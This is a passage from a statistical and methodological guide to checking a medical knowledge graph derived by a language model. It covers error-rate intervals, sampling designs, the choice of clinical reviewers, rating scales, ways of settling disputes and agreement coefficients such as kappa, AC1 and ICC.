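with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The extra terms move the centre of the interval towards 50% and prevent its width from reaching zero. For six false edges in 20, the interval runs from 14.5% to 51.9%.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its upper end is the error rate at which a sample of 20 would contain six or fewer false edges only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which the sample would contain six or more 2.5% of the time. For six false edges in 20, the interval runs from 11.9% to 54.3%. It is wider than the Wilson interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average and can fall somewhat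 short.

For the contraindications, the choice of interval makes no practical difference, since an error rate of 12% would be alarming too. The exact figure is also slightly too cautious, because the usual version of the calculation assumes that the sample is a small part of the stratum, and this sample is a fifth of it (20 of 100 contraindications). Klie and colleagues advise using the hypergeometric distribution instead when the sample exceeds about a tenth of the stratum.

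A third option is a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the sample with a prior assumption about the error rate. The interval can be read directly as a range that probably contains the true rate, but the graph's builder has to justify the prior. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) applies such intervals to knowledge graphs.

### When reviewers find no false edges

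A clean sample has a simple formula of its own. If a share p of the graph is false, a randomly chosen edge is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such edges are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that the clean sample leaves open at one-sided 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 edges, p is 5.8%. If more than 5.8% of the graph's edges were false, a random sample of 50 would contain no false edges less than one time in 20. Software that calculates a two-sided exact interval will give 7.1%, because it allows only 2.5% for the upper end. For quick estimates, 3/n is close enough once n reaches about 30.

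| Edges reviewed, none false | Highest error rate still possible (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To rule out an error rate of 1% or more, reviewers therefore need to check 299 edges and find no errors. The size of the graph barely affects how many edges they need to check, unless the sample is a large part of the graph. In simulations with graphs that were about 90% accurate, Marchesin and Silvello needed an average of 116 edges for a margin of error of five percentage points when the graph had 1,860 edges, and 131 when it had over 100 million.

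The table also shows a weakness in the 1.25% error estimate for the invented graph. None of the 20 co-occurrence edges reviewed was false, but that leaves open an error rate of up to 13.9%, or about 1,100 false edges in the largest stratum. The overall rate could therefore be above 11%. The textbook formula for a stratified sample gives 1.25% plus or minus 1.8 points, because it assumes that a stratum with no errors in the sample has none at all. Twenty reviews of each type were enough to reveal a problem with the contraindications, but far too few to establish that the graph as a whole was accurate.

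Requiring 299 edges without an error is also a harsh test. A graph in which only 0.5% of edges are false, half the permitted rate, would pass 22% of the time. The builder can allow one error instead, but must then review 473 edges to rule out the same 1% error rate. The builder has to choose between these plans before the review starts. If the builder reviews 299 edges, finds one error and only then decides to continue to 473, the chance of approving a graph with a 1% error rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

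Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, for decisions of this kind. The builder sets an acceptable error rate, a higher rate that would be unacceptable, and how much risk to tolerate of rejecting a good graph or approving a bad one. Software then calculates how many edges to review and how many errors to allow. In one version, reviewers check a second batch only if the first is inconclusive. Acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer reviews than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. Its only result is a decision to accept or reject, which suits a builder deciding whether to release a graph but is little use to anyone who wants to know its error rate.

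### Why 5.8% is the wrong figure for MedCo

MedCo's clinicians reviewed 50 edges, five of each type, and rejected none. If the edges had been a simple random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of false edges in the graph would be 5.8%. That limit doesn't apply because the sample had an equal number of edges from each type. For any single type, the limit is 45%, because only five edges were reviewed.

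The 5.8% limit would still be valid for the ten types taken together if they were equally common, but a few generic types account for most of MedCo's edges. If one type made up 60% of the graph, only five of the sampled edges would represent it. Even if 45% of that type's edges were false, which is 27% of the whole graph, MedCo's design would produce a sample with no false edges one time in 20. A simple random sample of 50 edges from the same graph would contain no false edges about once in seven million tries.

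Weighting can't fix this, because if the rate is zero in every type, the overall estimate is zero whatever the shares are, and only the uncertainty grows. The 27% is a worst case, and nothing in the ratings suggests that MedCo is near it, but 50 edges chosen this way can't rule it out. Even the 45% limit assumes that the builders picked the five edges of each type at random, which the paper doesn't state.

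### Grouping edges to save time

Reviewers work faster when consecutive links concern the same thing. Gao and colleagues timed people checking facts about films. Checking 174 facts about 174 different people and films took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 facts about 24 people and films took 1.4 hours. The margin of error was just under five points in both cases. They estimated that a reviewer needs about 45 seconds to identify the person or film and 25 seconds to check each fact.

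Two-stage cluster sampling picks subjects at random, giving those with more facts a higher chance, and then picks a few facts at random from each. In a medical graph, the builder might draw furosemide and then five of the edges that start from it. A code already identifies each subject, so the time saved would come from the reviewer reading up on furosemide once and then judging several of its edges in quick succession. For very familiar drugs, there may be little time to save.

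The drawback is that errors cluster too. If a language model takes "fluid and electrolyte disorders" to mean low potassium, it may get many edges of that code wrong in the same way, and five of them provide less information than five unrelated edges. Marchesin and Silvello correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of edges reviewed per code and ρ measures how similar edges of the same code are in being correct or false. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 60 edges in groups of five and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 60 edges are worth 30. If none is false, the limit on the error rate is 9.5% instead of 4.9%. A clean sample also gives no information about ρ, because it contains no errors that could cluster, so the builder has to assume a value.

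*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tests a clustered and stratified sampling design on links between phrases in biomedical research abstracts and entries in medical vocabularies. Links for the same phrase form a cluster. Experts checked 2,749 of 11,184 links, which gave an estimated accuracy of 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. The researchers calculate that this took about 29% less time than checking a simple random sample of the same size.

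That comparison makes the design look better than it was. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of about 134 links would have given the same margin of error at that accuracy. The larger sample had other uses, such as separate estimates for five groups of terms, but a builder who wanted only the overall accuracy could have reviewed far fewer links.

Clustering has not been properly tested on inferred medical relations. The human judgements in these studies concern films, sport, general knowledge and the meaning of phrases. Marchesin and Silvello included a graph of links between genes and diseases, but they generated artificial labels for it because expert review would have cost too much.

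### What the ten most frequent types leave out

The researchers sampled only MedCo's ten most frequent labels, leaving out the other 18. Those 18 include all three contraindication labels, `causes`, `prevents`, `diagnostic_of` and all four labels particular to pairs of procedures. These gaps hardly affect an estimate of the overall error rate, because the missing labels are rare. In the invented graph, even if all 100 contraindications were false, they would add only one percentage point to that rate.

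Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues expected specific labels such as contraindications to be rare, because they need stronger or more distinctive evidence than broad associations do. MedCo's filter for associated codes probably makes them even rarer, because doctors try to avoid giving contraindicated drugs to patients they could harm. Many genuine contraindications will therefore never reach the language model. The links it does label as contraindications come from combinations that doctors use, sometimes because they have accepted the risk and sometimes because the combination is safe and the label is wrong. A perfect score for `treats` doesn't imply a low error rate for contraindications.

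Labels also differ in how much harm an error can cause. A false `co_occurs_with` edge would hardly change what a doctor does, but a false contraindication could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that a patient needs. Rare labels can therefore account for much of the clinical risk in a graph that doctors consult. In a graph that serves only to improve predictions, as MedCo does, a few false contraindications matter much less.

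False edges with common labels can be dangerous too. Handler's false edge about anticoagulants and haemorrhage, for example, was labelled `treats`. Builders can therefore define risk strata by subject as well as by label, for instance by grouping all edges that involve anticoagulants, insulin or pregnancy.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a few dangerous edges scattered through a large graph. If ten of 10,000 edges are dangerously false, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to check about 2,600. Searching where such errors are likely is more efficient, for example among drugs that the graph links to the same disease with both `treats` and `contraindicated_for`. Software can help with the search, but Klie and colleagues warn that an error rate calculated from edges found this way is biased. The builder should correct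 any errors among these edges, but include the edges in the estimate only if they also turn up in the random sample.

For the invented graph, clinicians could reasonably check all 100 contraindications, as Xu and colleagues did for every edge in their graph, and a simple random sample of 299 of the other 9,900 edges. About 57 of the 299 would be treatment edges. If none of the 299 were false, the error rate among the 9,900 edges would be below 1% at 95% confidence, although the upper limit for treatment edges alone would be about 5%. At two minutes an edge, the review would take each clinician a little over 13 hours.

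## Choosing reviewers and defining a correct link

Thirteen hours of clinician review won't establish much if the clinician doesn't know the drugs, or if two clinicians interpret the same edge as different claims. The formulas for error rates only work if reviewers can recognize a false edge, so the builder needs reviewers with the relevant knowledge and a question that has a definite answer.

### Matching reviewers to edges

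Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe MedCo's reviewers as two frontline clinicians but don't give their specialties. In the acknowledgements, they thank two physicians for validating the methodology and results. If these are the same people, physicians judged all 50 edges, including the 15 labelled `interacts_with`, `co_prescribed_with` or `causes_adverse_event`. A pharmacist would have been at least as good a choice to review those 15.

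Researchers studying medication problems have divided the work differently. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, seven German hospital pharmacists rated drug interactions in two rounds. In *The Role of Community Pharmacists*, pharmacists looked for medication problems in patients with kidney disease, then a kidney specialist and two general practitioners rated how much each proposed intervention would have mattered to the patient. A similar division would suit a graph, with a pharmacist judging whether two drugs interact and a doctor judging how much harm the interaction does.

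| Edges | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|
| Drug interactions and drugs that doctors shouldn't combine | Clinical pharmacist or clinical pharmacologist |
| Treatments for a disease | Doctor who treats that disease |
| Contraindications and adverse events | The same doctor and a pharmacist |
| Complications and later stages of a disease | Specialist in the original disease |
| Medication before, during or after a procedure | Surgeon or anaesthetist |
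| What a code or code group includes | Clinical coder |

A clinician can say whether potassium chloride treats low potassium, but may not know that the group "fluid and electrolyte disorders" also includes high potassium. The coder can therefore list the main members of each group before the review starts. The coder has to do this only once per code, and a sample of 50 edges contains at most 100 codes.

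Even specialists need to be told which reference to use. In *Validation of a transparent decision model to rate drug interactions*, a clinical pharmacologist graded 200 possible interactions from A to E, where E means contraindicated. The grades matched those of MMX, a drug information source, in only 89 cases (45%), and MMX had no entry for 62 of the 200. A builder who tells reviewers to look up links they aren't sure about should therefore name the reference and explain that a missing entry doesn't make an edge false.

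A small team can cover many specialties if it is given reference answers. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked verdicts on language models' treatment decisions for 69 types of cancer. They didn't need to be experts in each cancer because the researchers gave them the guideline's answer to every case. Inferred edges don't come with reference answers, though the builder could attach the relevant passage where a guideline covers the claim. However, the edges that most need an expert are probably those that no guideline mentions.

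### How many reviewers, and how independent

Using one reviewer per edge costs the least, but there is then no way to tell how much the result depends on that person. For *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025), a single paediatrically trained doctor built a graph from a World Health Organization guideline and then reviewed the 432 questions that software generated from the graph. The paper acknowledges that this rules out any measure of agreement between reviewers. Because the same doctor did both steps, a misreading of the guideline could also have gone unnoticed.

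The two oncologists used a compromise. Each reviewed 125 items, of which 25 were the same for both, so their 250 ratings covered 225 items. The same 250 ratings could cover 125 edges twice or 83 edges three times:

| Plan for 250 ratings | Edges covered | Highest error rate still possible if none is false (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| One rating each, 25 edges rated twice | 225 | 1.3% |
| Two ratings each | 125 | 2.4% |
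| Three ratings each | 83 | 3.5% |

The first plan looks best only because the calculation assumes nobody misses a false edge. A second reviewer helps catch such misses, which matter more for a contraindication than for `co_occurs_with`. A builder could reasonably use one rating per edge, with some overlap between reviewers, for the harmless labels and two or three independent ratings for the dangerous ones.

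Reviewers' independence from the system's builders also matters. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three physicians, one of them an author, compared two versions of a system that answers questions about hospital records, without knowing which version had produced which answer. One version did 24 percentage points better by majority vote, but only 2 points better in the ratings of the one physician with no earlier connection to the author. That physician was still in specialist training, while the other two had over 20 years' experience, so seniority may explain the gap equally well. Either way, the result depended heavily on the choice of reviewers. MedCo's reviewers came from the health system of the researchers' own university. This is convenient and common, but a reviewer from elsewhere would have made the ratings more convincing.

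### From an edge to a statement

Reviewers should judge each link as a sentence, because two codes with a label between them leave too much to guess. In *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017) derived links between diseases and symptoms from the records of 273,174 emergency visits, using statistical models that predate today's language models. Physicians rated each link as a statement of the form "disease A causes symptom B", which made its direction clear.

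MedCo's inventory contains definitions that could serve the same purpose. Its definition of `complicates`, for example, also covers complications of a disease's treatment. Low blood sugar therefore `complicates` diabetes, even though the usual cause is insulin or another diabetes drug. A reviewer who sees only the label and not the definition might reject that edge.

The definition of a correct link should also specify the patient population. Moodley, Rieswijk and colleagues (2021), in *InContext*, examined how databases record the approved uses of drugs and found entries that omitted essential conditions from the official label. Alprostadil, for example, keeps a fetal blood vessel open in newborns with certain heart defects until surgeons can operate. The database DrugCentral listed some of these defects as uses of the drug, but omitted the patients' age and the fact that the treatment is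 only temporary. Another entry wrongly listed digitalis poisoning as a use of digoxin, which causes it.

Moodley and colleagues recorded the missing conditions under five headings: other drugs given at the same time, other therapies, accompanying diseases, genetic subtypes of the disease, and timing (the patient's age or the stage of disease or treatment). Their written protocol includes instructions for annotators on how to fill in each one.

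The statement that reviewers judge has to be as broad as the edge in the graph. Suppose the graph contains temozolomide → `treats` → brain cancer, and the builder tries to be more precise by asking reviewers whether temozolomide, combined with radiotherapy, treats newly diagnosed glioblastoma. They will say yes, because that is an approved use. But glioblastoma is only one kind of brain cancer, so nobody has judged the broader claim in the graph. If the builder narrows either the statement or the edge, the other has to change too.

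### Beta blockers and heart failure

Breadth causes the most trouble when a code covers a whole class of drugs. Take this edge:

selective beta blockers (C07AB) → `treats` → heart failure

Most doctors would recognize it as textbook medicine. Fine, in *Medications for Heart Failure*, calls beta blockers a mainstay of treatment when the heart's ejection fraction is reduced. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. However, the evidence concerns particular drugs. According to Pharmacology2000, a teaching site, only bisoprolol, carvedilol and the slow-release form of metoprolol, metoprolol succinate, have been shown to reduce deaths in the strongest class of trials, and doctors should not substitute other beta blockers for them. Carvedilol has a code outside C07AB. The others divide the class as follows:

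| Drug in C07AB | Code | Established treatment for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Bisoprolol | C07AB07 | Yes |
| Metoprolol succinate | C07AB02 | Yes |
| Nebivolol | C07AB12 | Sources differ |
| Metoprolol tartrate | C07AB02 | No |
| Atenolol | C07AB03 | No |

Nebivolol is a borderline case. It isn't one of Pharmacology2000's three drugs, but Guideline Central's (2026) summary of the new European guideline gives a recommended dose for it.

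Whether the atenolol edge is unsupported or false depends on how the statement is worded. "Atenolol helps patients with heart failure" is unsupported, since a lack of trials doesn't prove that the drug fails. "Atenolol is an established treatment for heart failure" is false, and a reviewer can confirm this from a guideline. The second wording is better for a review because a reviewer can judge it even when trials are lacking.

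The diagnosis is also too broad. Fine notes that doctors don't generally recommend beta blockers for heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction, except to treat other conditions such as a fast heart rhythm. The code group for heart failure includes both this kind and heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction. The European guideline of August 2026 extends "reduced" to ejection fractions of up to 50% and abolishes the intermediate category, so the term now covers more patients than it did in July. Each rating should therefore include the date of the guideline the reviewer had in mind.

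On MedCo's scale, three clinicians with the same medical knowledge could score this edge differently. One could give it a 5 while thinking of bisoprolol, another a 4 because most of it is right, and a third a 3 because it depends on the drug. To prevent this, the builder has to define what a claim about a group means. A workable rule is that the claim has to hold for every member that accounts for a noticeable share of the records, say 5%. If only one member had to fit, almost any class edge would pass, and if every member had to fit, rarely used drugs would cause reviewers to reject edges that are sound in practice. Under the 5% rule, the beta blocker edge would be incorrect in any hospital that often uses atenolol or metoprolol tartrate.

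The builder can then replace the failed edge with narrower ones, such as bisoprolol → `treats` → heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. This doesn't work for metoprolol, because both forms share the ATC code C07AB02. MedCo started from National Drug Codes, which distinguish the two forms because they identify individual products, but it lost the distinction when it converted those codes to ATC.

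An edge for calcium channel blockers is easier to correct. AAFP's *Management of Heart Failure* summarizes US guidelines, which advise against one branch of the class, the nondihydropyridines, when the ejection fraction is 50% or less. An edge that marks the whole class as `contraindicated_for` heart failure is therefore too broad. The nondihydropyridines verapamil and diltiazem have their own ATC subgroup (C08D), so moving the edge down one level corrects the drug side.

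### Two, four or five levels

On a binary scale, reviewers mark each edge as correct or incorrect. In *MedKGent* (2025), two experts marked each of 2,767 edges extracted from research abstracts as valid or not. The share of invalid edges is an error rate, the quantity used in the sampling formulas. However, reviewers must also mark partly true edges as correct or incorrect, and they may disagree about which.

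Rotmensch and colleagues used four levels: the disease always, sometimes, rarely or never causes the symptom. These levels describe how often the disease causes the symptom, so a reviewer can be certain about any of them. For the main result, the researchers counted everything except "never" as correct, and in an appendix they also counted "rarely" as incorrect. Their best model's top 13 symptoms for gallstones included three that the physicians rated "rarely" (chills, diarrhoea and flank pain) and none that they rated "never". All 13 links are therefore correct by the first rule, but only 10 (77%) are correct by the second. Either rule can be reasonable, because a symptom checker may need rare symptoms while a list of typical symptoms doesn't. But a builder who chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can pick whichever makes the model look better.

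A four-level scale can also measure degree. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), three doctoral students of clinical medicine rated how consistent a benchmark's scoring points were with a medical encyclopedia, using the levels inconsistent, low, medium and high. Without a middle option, reviewers can't stay neutral, but those who don't know have to guess.

A five-point scale allows finer distinctions than a binary one, though it isn't clear that people use it consistently. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), volunteers rated political texts on a five-point scale. On average, about half of them chose the most common score for a text. When the researchers merged the five points into two, the share rose to about 72%. Some increase was to be expected because merging levels can never lower raw agreement,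 so the rise alone doesn't show that binary scales are better.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a pilot with the opposite result. Online workers judged whether two sentences reported the same scientific finding, and their chance-corrected agreement was higher with a five-point scale than with a yes-or-no question (0.45 against 0.21, where 1 is perfect). The workers answering yes or no had to decide for themselves how similar the findings must be to count as the same. Neither study involved clinicians or medical claims, but together they suggest that the number of levels matters less than whether reviewers know where one level ends and the next begins.

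### Splitting MedCo's midpoint

A rating of 3, the middle of MedCo's scale, means "not sure / depends on context", which combines the reviewer's uncertainty with a property of the edge. A heart specialist who is sure that the beta blocker edge depends on context would give a 3, and so would a skin specialist who doesn't know whether the edge is correct. The builder would need to narrow the edge in the first case and ask somebody else in the second, but can't tell the two cases apart from the rating alone.

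The midpoint also counts as a 3 in the average, so a "not sure" lowers the mean as much as a judgment that the edge is half wrong, which rewards guessing. This hardly affected MedCo's result, since at most three of the 100 ratings were 3s, but it could distort a review of more doubtful edges. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) has the same problem in its risk scale, where the midpoint means "moderate or uncertain risk".

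Drug interaction databases have long distinguished between different aspects of an interaction. The Lexicomp database, as described in *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients*, gives each interaction separate ratings for what to do about it, how severe it is and how reliable the evidence is. The Austrian tool Medis, described in *Evaluation of risk factor management of patients*, classifies interactions as severe, moderate, minor or of unknown relevance.

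A review of inferred edges could use four fields in the same spirit:

| Field | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the statement true as written? | Correct, incorrect, cannot judge |
| Confidence | How sure are you, and did you look it up? | Certain, fairly sure, guessing; name of any source |
| Context | What would have to be added to make it true? | Nothing, or a condition under one of the five *InContext* headings |
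| Potential harm | What could happen if a doctor relied on it and it was wrong? | Nothing, minor harm, serious harm |

Reviewers can no longer answer "depends on context" when judging correctness. If an edge is true only under a condition that the statement leaves out, they mark it incorrect and record the missing condition in the context field. They would rate the class edge for beta blockers "incorrect, certain, only some drugs and only with reduced ejection fraction, serious harm". None of the five headings covers "only some drugs", so the builder would need to add a sixth for code breadth.

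Harm needs a separate field because it doesn't follow from correctness. MedCo's clinicians would give a 1 to both digoxin as a treatment for digitalis poisoning and a false `co_occurs_with` edge, but only the first could kill someone. Harm can also depend on the patient. *The curse and blessing of abundance* points out that an interaction may be serious for an older person with several diseases and minor for others. Reviewers should therefore rate the worst result that is reasonably likely, not the average one.

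Four fields take longer to fill in than one. The students who compared medical answers needed about two minutes for each question. Moodley and colleagues' annotators needed 5 to 20 minutes for each drug label, and a careful entry in the context field may take closer to that long. At that rate, each reviewer would need 4 to 17 hours for 50 edges. Builders can save time by asking for context only when a reviewer doesn't mark the edge as correct.

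### What a mean can hide

Suppose clinicians rate 50 edges, and everyone gives 49 of them a 5. Everyone gives the last edge, digoxin → `treats` → digitalis poisoning, a 1. The mean is (49 × 5 + 1) / 50 = 4.92, which is higher than MedCo's 4.84, even though MedCo's clinicians rejected no edges and the edge rejected here could kill a patient.

A sample with two edges that both clinicians find wrong and 48 perfect ones has a mean of exactly 4.84. Its standard deviation would distinguish it from MedCo's sample, at 0.79 instead of 0.29, but few readers will infer the number of false edges from a standard deviation. The mean is misleading because small doubts can lower it as much as outright errors do. Eight edges that both clinicians find "somewhat correct" have the same effect on it as two that both find wrong.

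Averaging can also hide disagreement between reviewers. If one rates an edge 5 and the other rates it 1, the mean is 3, which on MedCo's scale looks like shared uncertainty. Reporting counts avoids both problems. "One of 50 edges incorrect, with serious potential harm" is shorter than a mean with a standard deviation, and the builder can see from it what to do next.

### Two experts and a written standard

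Reviewers may disagree on what counts as correct, even with a binary scale and a source text. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) had four language models extract links from the same 9,978 research abstracts about cancer drugs that release the brakes on the immune system. Two experts, one of them a physician with training in oncology, independently marked a sample of 51 links as correct or incorrect.

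The two experts agreed on only 55% of the 51 edges. Cohen's kappa was 0.05, barely above the 0 expected by chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement to one expert being consistently stricter than the other. If either expert had worked alone, the study would have reported an accuracy that looked precise but mostly reflected how strict that expert was.

The researchers then wrote a standard for judging each edge only by whether the cited sentence supported it. Both experts rescored the same 51 edges, again separately, and this time agreed on 47 (92%). The researchers settled the other four by applying the standard clause by clause, without deferring to the more senior person. All four decisions matched the physician's answers, but siding with the second expert on all four would have produced the same total of 48 correct edges.

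The experts had seen these edges before and may have learned each other's views, so they scored 100 new edges under the same standard and agreed on 94. This figure is more convincing because nobody had written the standard with those edges in mind. But it comes from the same two people, so it doesn't show that two new reviewers using the standard would agree as often. The experts could also see which model had produced each edge, which the researchers list as a limitation.

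Xie and colleagues left the six new disagreements unresolved and calculated accuracy under two rules. The strict rule counts an edge as correct only if both experts accepted it, while the lenient rule requires only one acceptance. Of all 151 edges, 138 (91.4%) were correct under the strict rule and 144 (95.4%) under the lenient rule. Two of the four models had no errors in the first batch, in samples of only 12 and 13 edges, but their accuracy fell to 88% and 97% when more edges were reviewed.

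The published range is slightly too narrow because both totals include the first 51 edges after their disagreements were settled. The two experts disagreed on four of those edges, and siding with either expert gives 48 correct edges, so each must have accepted two of the four. Both experts therefore accepted 46 edges, and at least one accepted 50. Applying the two rules to every edge gives 136 to 146 correct out of 151, or 90.1% to 96.7%. The conclusion is the same, but a builder who wants to show how much the result depends on disagreements should count all of them, including those later settled.

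The 92% and 94% figures don't apply to a graph like MedCo's, because Xie and colleagues' experts only had to decide whether a sentence supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. Reviewers of inferred edges have no such sentence to check, which leaves more room for disagreement, so a written standard is probably even more necessary, but a builder shouldn't expect it to work as well.

### Settling disputes

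Reviewers will still disagree on some links, so the builder should decide how to handle disagreements before anyone sees a rating. Common methods differ mainly in how much later reviewers know about earlier answers.

In *LiveClin* (2026), one physician labelled each case, a second inspected the label, and the case went back to the first until they agreed. They settled 91.4% of 1,407 cases in the first loop and all but 12 of the rest in the second. This is efficient, but it's hard to know how often the inspector was persuaded and how often they agreed out of politeness. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a stricter method. For most of the disputed items, a physician worked out the answer from scratch without seeing either of the conflicting answers. They could also note the cause of the dispute, such as an ambiguous question or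 a different version of a guideline.

A majority vote among three physicians, as in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), always gives an answer to a yes-or-no question, but that answer can be wrong if two generalists outvote the only specialist.

Many disputes about edges come from the wording of the statement rather than from medical disagreement. If one reviewer took "heart failure" to mean reduced ejection fraction and the other didn't, a third opinion wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. The reviewers' comments should therefore go first to the person who wrote the statement, who corrects any unclear wording, and the edge if necessary, before both reviewers answer again. If the disagreement is medical, the edge goes to a specialist who sees the statement but not the earlier ratings. Edges that are still disputed stay in the results as undecided, and the builder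 reports the error rate twice, counting them first as correct and then as errors.

Excluding edges that reviewers decline to judge can make the error rate look much lower than it is. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts judged 500 items from the records of patients with a blood cancer. The experts agreed directly on 326, an adjudicator settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31 (6.2%) because the experts or the adjudicator declined to answer. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but suppose a review of 500 edges excluded 31 and found that 5 of the other 469 were false. The reported error rate would be 1.1%. The true rate could be as high as 7.2% if the excluded edges were false too, and difficult edges are more likely than easy ones to be false.

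### A rating guide for three relation types

The following guide is an invented, untested example. It shows how short a written standard can be and uses MedCo's definitions for the direction of each relation.

Reviewers should judge the statement for every edge as written. A statement about a group is correct only if it holds for each member that makes up at least 5% of the group's records; the coder's list is attached. If a statement would be true only under an extra condition, reviewers should mark it incorrect and write the condition in the context field. If they don't know and can't find out within ten minutes, they should choose "cannot judge". They should name any source they used, with its date.

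| | `treats` (drug → diagnosis) | `complicates` (diagnosis → diagnosis) | `contraindicated_for` (drug → diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A is an established treatment for B. | A arises as a complication of B or of its treatment. | Doctors should normally avoid A in patients who have B. |
| Reviewers | Two doctors who treat B | Two doctors who treat B | A doctor who treats B and a pharmacist |
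| Counts as correct | A cures, controls or relieves B, and the named guideline or drug label supports this use. | A is a recognized complication, even if uncommon. | The named guideline or label advises against A. |
| Doesn't count | A only prevents B, or treats something that often accompanies it. | A and B share a cause, or only the reverse is true. | The source only advises a lower dose or closer monitoring. |
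| Correct example | Bisoprolol → heart failure with reduced ejection fraction | Pneumonia → influenza | Verapamil → heart failure with reduced ejection fraction |
| Incorrect example | Digoxin → digitalis poisoning | Influenza → pneumonia (reversed) | All calcium channel blockers → heart failure (too broad) |

The reviewers would first try the guide on about 20 edges from outside the sample and compare their answers. The builder would clarify the guide's wording wherever they disagreed, then keep it fixed once the real review began. The trial edges would not count towards the result.

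## Measuring whether reviewers agree

After two clinicians rate the same edges using the same guide, the builder can calculate how closely their ratings match. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of edges that both rated the same.

The average gap between the two clinicians' ratings of an edge is a more informative measure of agreement than MedCo's standard deviation of 0.29. According to the recovered scores, that gap was between 0.20 and 0.32 points in MedCo's review. The standard deviation is calculated after averaging the two ratings of each edge, which removes the differences between the clinicians. If one clinician gave all 50 edges a 5 and the other gave them all a 1, every edge would score 3 and the standard deviation would be 0, although they disagreed about everything. It would be about 2 if they agreed perfectly, with both giving a 5 to the same 25 edges and a 1 to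 the rest.

### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can be high even if one reviewer pays no attention. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, shows this with invented observers who each answer yes or no for 100 cases. Observers A and B each answer yes for 20 cases, 10 of which are the same, so they agree on 80 cases. Observer C answers no every time and also agrees with A on 80 cases.

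Cohen's kappa separates B from C by subtracting the agreement that the observers' habits would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement, which is the product of the two reviewers' shares for each rating, summed over all ratings. For A and B, pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. For A and C, pₑ is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means that the reviewers agreed less often than expected by chance.

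### Choosing a coefficient

Plain kappa treats a 5 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 5 and a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, gives the usual weights for ratings x and y:

w = 1 − (|x − y| / (highest rating − lowest rating))ᵃ

On a five-point scale, a one-point gap receives a credit of 0.75 with linear weights (a = 1) and 0.94 with quadratic weights (a = 2). These credits replace the simple matches in both pₒ and pₑ.

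Most of the other coefficients use the same formula as kappa but define chance agreement differently. Prevalence-adjusted kappa, often called PABAK, sets pₑ to 1/q, where q is the number of possible ratings, regardless of how often the reviewers use each rating. For a yes-or-no question, PABAK equals 2pₒ − 1.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another definition. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that reviewers agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they probably guess on only some of the cases. He estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the ratings are spread over the scale. His coefficient, AC1, uses

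pₑ = [1 / (q − 1)] × sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of all ratings, from both reviewers together, that fall in category k. If nearly all ratings are the same, pₑ is close to zero. AC2 adds partial credit for ordered scales and multiplies this pₑ by the average of all the weights times q.

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the reviewers' ratings, but its pₑ is the sum of pₖ², which is large when one rating dominates. To correct for small samples, it raises pₒ by (1 − pₒ)/N, where N is the total number of ratings.

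The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats ratings as measurements on a numerical scale:

ICC = variance between edges / (variance between edges + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

ICC(2,1), a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient, is lower if one reviewer is consistently stricter than the others. Other versions are not affected by such a difference, so researchers should state which one they used.

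| Coefficient | Most suitable for |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers; binary or unordered ratings |
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers; ordered ratings |
| PABAK | Binary ratings that are nearly all the same |
| AC1 | Binary or unordered ratings that are nearly all the same; any number of reviewers |
| AC2 | The same situation with ordered ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any type of rating; any number of reviewers; missing ratings |
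| ICC | Numerical ratings, such as strength from 0 to 1; two or more reviewers |

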